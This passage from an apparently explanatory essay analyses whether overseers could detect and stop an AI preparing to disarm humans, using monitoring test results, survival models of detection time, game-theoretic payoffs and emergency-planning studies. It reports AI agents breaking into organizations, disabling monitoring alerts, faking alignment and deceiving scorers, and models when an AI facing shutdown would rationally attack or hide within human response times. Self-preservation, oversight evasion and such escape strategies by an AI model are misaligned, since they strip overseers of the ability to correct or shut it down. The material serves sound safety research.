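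However, the calculation assumes that each step gives overseers an independent chance to notice. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios, the monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only 8 every time. It must have caught the other 12 in some trials but not all, which puts the average catch rate between 23 and 47 percent. Even if each trial had independently had only a 23 percent chance of catching an attack, the monitoring would have missed only about three of the 40 in all ten trials. It seems to have been unable to detect many of the 20 it missed, so running it again would have helped little. An AI that found a kind of attack the monitoring couldn't detect could take 200 steps with little more risk of being caught than if it took one.

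These attacks were designed as a test, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary misbehavior the monitoring misses.

Optimists also expect warnings, because before any AI can disarm people flawlessly, less capable ones should try something similar and fail. The incidents of 2026 partly support this, because agents broke into real organizations while writing down much of what they were doing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic extended their monitoring afterwards.

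Bostrom anticipated this reply and suggested that accidents might become rarer as AI improved. People would then conclude that smarter systems are safer, and they would be right until a system was smart enough to wait before misbehaving. Warnings also help only if someone draws the right lesson. OpenAI found and repaired the server its agents had taken over in early July, then restarted the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

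Correcting visible failures may also leave hidden ones in place. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic produced a misaligned version of Claude. During safety testing, the model reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed every evaluation. Because the researchers made the model misaligned on purpose, the experiment shows that this behavior is possible but not how often it would arise by accident.

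Humans could fail to notice an AI's attack in time even if it left traces. OpenAI's agents left abundant evidence in July, yet the company took more than a week to recognize the attack.

### The odds of staying hidden

A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Suppose overseers have the same chance every day of discovering an AI's preparations, and let *m* be the median number of days until they do. The chance that the AI is still hidden after *t* days is

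2^(−*t*/*m*)

The table uses two of Mandiant's 2025 medians for human intruders, 14 days for all intrusions and 122 days for espionage.

| Days the AI needs | Chance of staying hidden, median 14 days | Chance of staying hidden, median 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 7 | 71% | 96% |
| 30 | 23% | 84% |
| 90 | 1% | 60% |

An AI that needs a week to disarm humans is likely to get it, even if overseers detect it as quickly as a typical human intruder is detected. One that needs a month would probably fail if it were detected that quickly, but would probably succeed if it hid as well as a spy.

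The model fits even the human data badly. With a median of 14 days, it predicts that victims discover 29 percent of intrusions within a week and that only about one in 8,000 lasts more than six months. In Mandiant's data, the figures were 41.5 percent and almost 12 percent. The daily chance of discovery evidently varies widely between intruders.

Assuming two groups of intruders fits the data much better. Suppose half are careless and stay hidden for a median of 4 days, and half are careful, with a median of 100 days. The overall median is still about 14 days, but the share that stays hidden for at least 30 days rises from 23 percent to 41 percent. Among the careful half, it is 81 percent. An AI capable of planning to disarm its overseers would presumably be careful, so the overall median is misleadingly short for it, even if AIs hide no better than people.

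If a fifth of intruders are never found and the rest follow the simple model with a 14-day median, the chance that an intruder stays hidden for 30 days rises from 23 to 38 percent.

The model also omits the time people need to respond. If they need *r* days, they must discover the AI at least *r* days before it finishes, so its chance of success becomes

2^(−(*t* − *r*)/*m*)

If the median time to detection is 14 days and humans take three days to respond, an AI that needs seven days succeeds 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent if they responded immediately. An AI that needs three days or less always succeeds in this model, because even immediate discovery comes too late.

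This matters most when many copies work together. Ten copies give overseers ten chances of discovery a day, but if the work divides perfectly, they finish a 30-day job in three days. If the chances are independent, these effects cancel, and the ten copies are as likely as a single copy to finish undiscovered, at 23 percent. But people still need the same amount of time to respond. If that takes three days, overseers would stop a single copy in 74 percent of attempts and the ten copies in none.

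In reality, the daily chance of detection would also change as both sides learned. After one discovery, a developer can search its records for similar cases, as Anthropic did in July 2026. An AI that learns which actions set off alerts can avoid them. The model is therefore not a forecast, but it shows that a shorter median detection time helps little against an AI that can finish within the response time.

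### How quickly an AI could disarm people

Whether an AI could disarm humans before they detect and respond to its misbehavior depends on how much of their ability to respond it has to remove. Delaying a shutdown at one company by a few hours could be quick, given that OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for part of the company's monitoring within three hours of the July 19 alert. An AI that needed only enough time to copy itself elsewhere might well succeed before humans responded.

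Making people permanently unable to retaliate is a much larger task. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. Today people maintain nearly all of it. An AI that had locked out every administrator would still need technicians to replace failed parts and utilities to supply electricity, and they could refuse. Building enough robots to do their work would probably take years and would be hard to hide.

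An AI might not need to replace these workers if they keep working. Staff at a power station don't know which computations their electricity supports, and the same grid serves homes and hospitals. Before switching the power off, they would have to learn of the danger, believe it and accept the harm an outage would cause. The second premise is therefore plausible for the first hours or days of a conflict, but much less plausible as an account of permanent disarmament, unless people fail to use the control they still have.

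### Dispersed infrastructure protects both sides

Thousands of people in different places can reach breakers, cables and backup tapes, and no software can stop all of them at once. This is a good reason to doubt the third premise.

But people coordinate their responses through far fewer systems. Ransomware groups already attack a victim's backups and login systems together, and some of OpenAI's agents have turned off alerts on an internal monitor. If nobody can log in, trust the logs or reach the person who authorizes a shutdown, the people beside the breakers may not know to act.

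Dispersal also protects an AI that has escaped. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures the United States might take on its own against an AI that was spreading around the world and threatening humanity: shutting down the internet, destroying electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and releasing specialized AI tools to fight the AI.

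The internet has few central points that anyone could switch off. Twelve organizations operate the 13 root servers that help translate website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. Even if the government took control of all twelve, stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. The largest network companies could instead stop announcing routes for traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States, and the AI might set up its own routes.

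Physically disconnecting the internet is no easier. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites, private lines and many smaller connections would still work. People would also lose much of their own ability to coordinate.

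A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground, but each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Many data centers might survive because buildings weaken the pulse. Other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

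The proposed AI tools would either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find and delete its copies. These tools don't exist yet and could escape control themselves. Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable and that preventing the situation is therefore paramount.

Still, the redundancy that would defeat a government's attempt to shut down the internet would also make it hard for an AI to cut people off from each other. The third premise therefore looks weak for humanity as a whole but strong for a single company that relies on a few administrator systems. The AI's escape from the company is the dangerous transition, because staff may be able to stop the AI before then by cutting power to one site, while afterwards governments would have to consider measures that would do enormous damage to their own countries.

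Other researchers at RAND are more hopeful that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligent attacker. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that such safeguards, if they worked, would also stop people from using an obedient AI to seize power.

### Whether an AI would take the risk

An AI that could disarm people might still decide not to try. Salib and Goldstein model this decision as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutting AIs down, retraining them and taking total control of them. The payoffs in the table are illustrative.

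| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and receive 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would have received from peace. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to attack in this sense because the law treats an AI as the company's property, and a replacement whose goals better fit the company's is worth more to it.

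If they are right, deterrence has a problem that faster detection cannot solve. A threat works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by behaving well. An AI that expects people to shut it down however it behaves has nothing more to lose, so additional penalties don't deter it.

A small extension of their numbers shows how much the AI's expectations matter. Suppose a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the AI and a failed one is worth nothing. If the AI expects people to leave it alone, peace is worth 3,000, and attacking is the better choice only if the chance of success exceeds 60 percent. If it expects to be shut down, peace is worth nothing, and any chance of success makes attacking better. In the simple survival model with a 14-day median, an AI that needs 30 days undetected has a 23 percent chance of success. It would attack at those odds if it expected to be shut down, but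 not if it expected to be left alone.

Salib and Goldstein therefore want to make peace more valuable to the AI. They doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would be enough, partly because people could revoke it. Such a right also works only for some payoffs. In their example, humans would get 5,000 from a one-sided attack, and the law moves 1,500 of that to the AI by making humans treat it better. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would give it 1,000, and humans still get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no transfer would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 2,999. They would then prefer to ignore the AI, and it would do better by attacking.

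Instead, they propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Trade would benefit humans and AIs year after year, and a war would end that trade and destroy some of the resources they were fighting over. If war destroyed a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect only 40 percent of the original total. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gave each side more than that.

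Even this plan requires people to see what the AI is doing. Salib and Goldstein would not grant AIs broad privacy rights, because an AI could use them to develop dangerous abilities in secret. They also argue that two sides are more likely to fight when neither can judge the other's strength. Trade would not remove the fear of a surprise attack. In their final model, cooperation is best for each side only if it expects the other to cooperate.

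These payoffs are assumptions, and there is very little other work to check them against. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay that builds on the model, notes that there is almost no formal analysis of conflict between humans and highly capable AIs. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that once AI surpasses human abilities, people can no longer enforce any such balance. Salib and Goldstein think the incentives for peace would last longer. An AI could disregard what it would lose in a war only if it were confident of winning with few losses and too fast for people to respond, even by destroying the resources it wanted. Slow detection would bring an AI closer to that position.

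Uncertainty is another reason for an AI to hold back. It may not know which monitors are reading its actions, whether a password is a trap, or what backups exist offline. It also cannot rehearse against the real people who would respond. Gruetzemacher expects strong preparations to deter an AI because they make a takeover harder to plan.

But an AI that holds back today may only be waiting for better odds, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. How long it can wait depends partly on when its developer plans to replace it. An AI that expects a better model to replace it within months might act despite poor odds, fail and give people a warning, while one that expects to stay in use could wait longer. *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* describes another possible case, in which an AI finds it too risky to design a successor that shares its goals and flees its developer instead.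 It would then act before it was strong enough to win, when early detection would help most.

### Planning for a loss of control

Governments and researchers have begun to plan for an AI that escapes human control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) used three scenarios, including loss of control, to examine how well the US government could detect and respond to threats from AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China can build on its existing emergency management system to handle such events.

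In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, a gap that the breaches of 2026 exposed when they came to light a year later. They recommended clear escalation rules and regular exercises, and warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

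RAND has also run an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played a committee of senior US national security officials and recommended a response to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, in which attribution emerged as a key need. Officials can hardly choose between cutting power to a data center and confronting a foreign government until they know whether the AI or that government is responsible.

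Gruetzemacher proposes different responses for different causes. If an AI is deliberately resisting, people should escalate in planned stages, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power and production. If the danger comes from systems interacting faster than people can supervise, automatic circuit breakers should stop them, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. In both cases, people would have to contain the threat and then remove it before restoring normal service, because an AI that had left dormant copies on scattered devices could return when the power came back on.

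His framework does not cover detection, though he suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than smaller ones. That is probably true once the damage begins, but by then it may be too late to stop them. The quiet preparation beforehand is much easier to interrupt but harder to detect.

Of the companies involved in the 2026 incidents, OpenAI is working toward automatic shutdown, while Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can recognize sabotage at all, according to Axios. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which have been fixed. Several Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that rogue AI could destroy humanity.

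Researchers still don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The Hugging Face attack cannot answer that question, or show whether an AI would risk conflict with people, because the agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer.

### Disarmament without a first harmful act

People may also make a series of reasonable decisions that together leave them unable to respond. For example, a hospital might let an AI schedule its staff, then stop training anyone to do the job by hand, and later retire the old software. The hospital could then no longer credibly threaten to switch the AI off. The AI would have done nothing wrong, so there would be no first harmful act from which to measure detection latency.

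Gruetzemacher treats "gradual disempowerment" as an accidental loss of control, citing Kulveit and colleagues (2025). People who depend on AI for long enough might lose essential skills, lose control of infrastructure or be unable to agree on switching the systems off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rates a gradual loss of control as more likely than a sudden one. At the highest level of its five-level warning scale, corrective measures no longer work.

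Monitors that look for sudden changes would miss a gradual loss of human control. If the share of a company's decisions that an AI makes without human review grows by 2 percent a month, no single month looks unusual, but the share doubles in about three years. To notice, someone would have to compare the share with a fixed limit instead of last month's figure.

Slow change gives people more time, and nobody needs to conceal it. A company that finds it is too dependent on AI can hire staff and rebuild its old procedures. But each department saves money by relying on AI, while the loss of a credible threat affects everyone, so no department has much reason to pay to keep its manual skills. An AI with aims of its own could also encourage dependence by giving good advice about where to automate next.

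An organization can measure its dependence on an AI by switching it off temporarily. Suppose a bank can survive one day without processing payments. If it needs two hours to restore manual processing in one year's drill and two days in the next, it has lost the ability to shut the AI down, even if monitoring shows normal behavior. The second drill would reveal the loss, but the bank would survive the drill only if it could switch the AI back on within a day.

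*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments to prepare for such vulnerability. It proposes emergency plans, restrictions on deployment and continued monitoring to prevent a loss of control if society reaches a state in which one could happen. The resulting condition, which it calls "perennial suspension," would last only as long as people maintained the safeguards, including during years when nothing went wrong.

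Gruetzemacher would also reduce the harm a shutdown does to people by securing supplies of food and medicine and adding backup power. These measures don't require solving the problem of aligning AI with human goals. They also make up for some of the time lost to slow detection, because officials who know their country can manage without the affected systems are more likely to order a shutdown before the evidence is complete.
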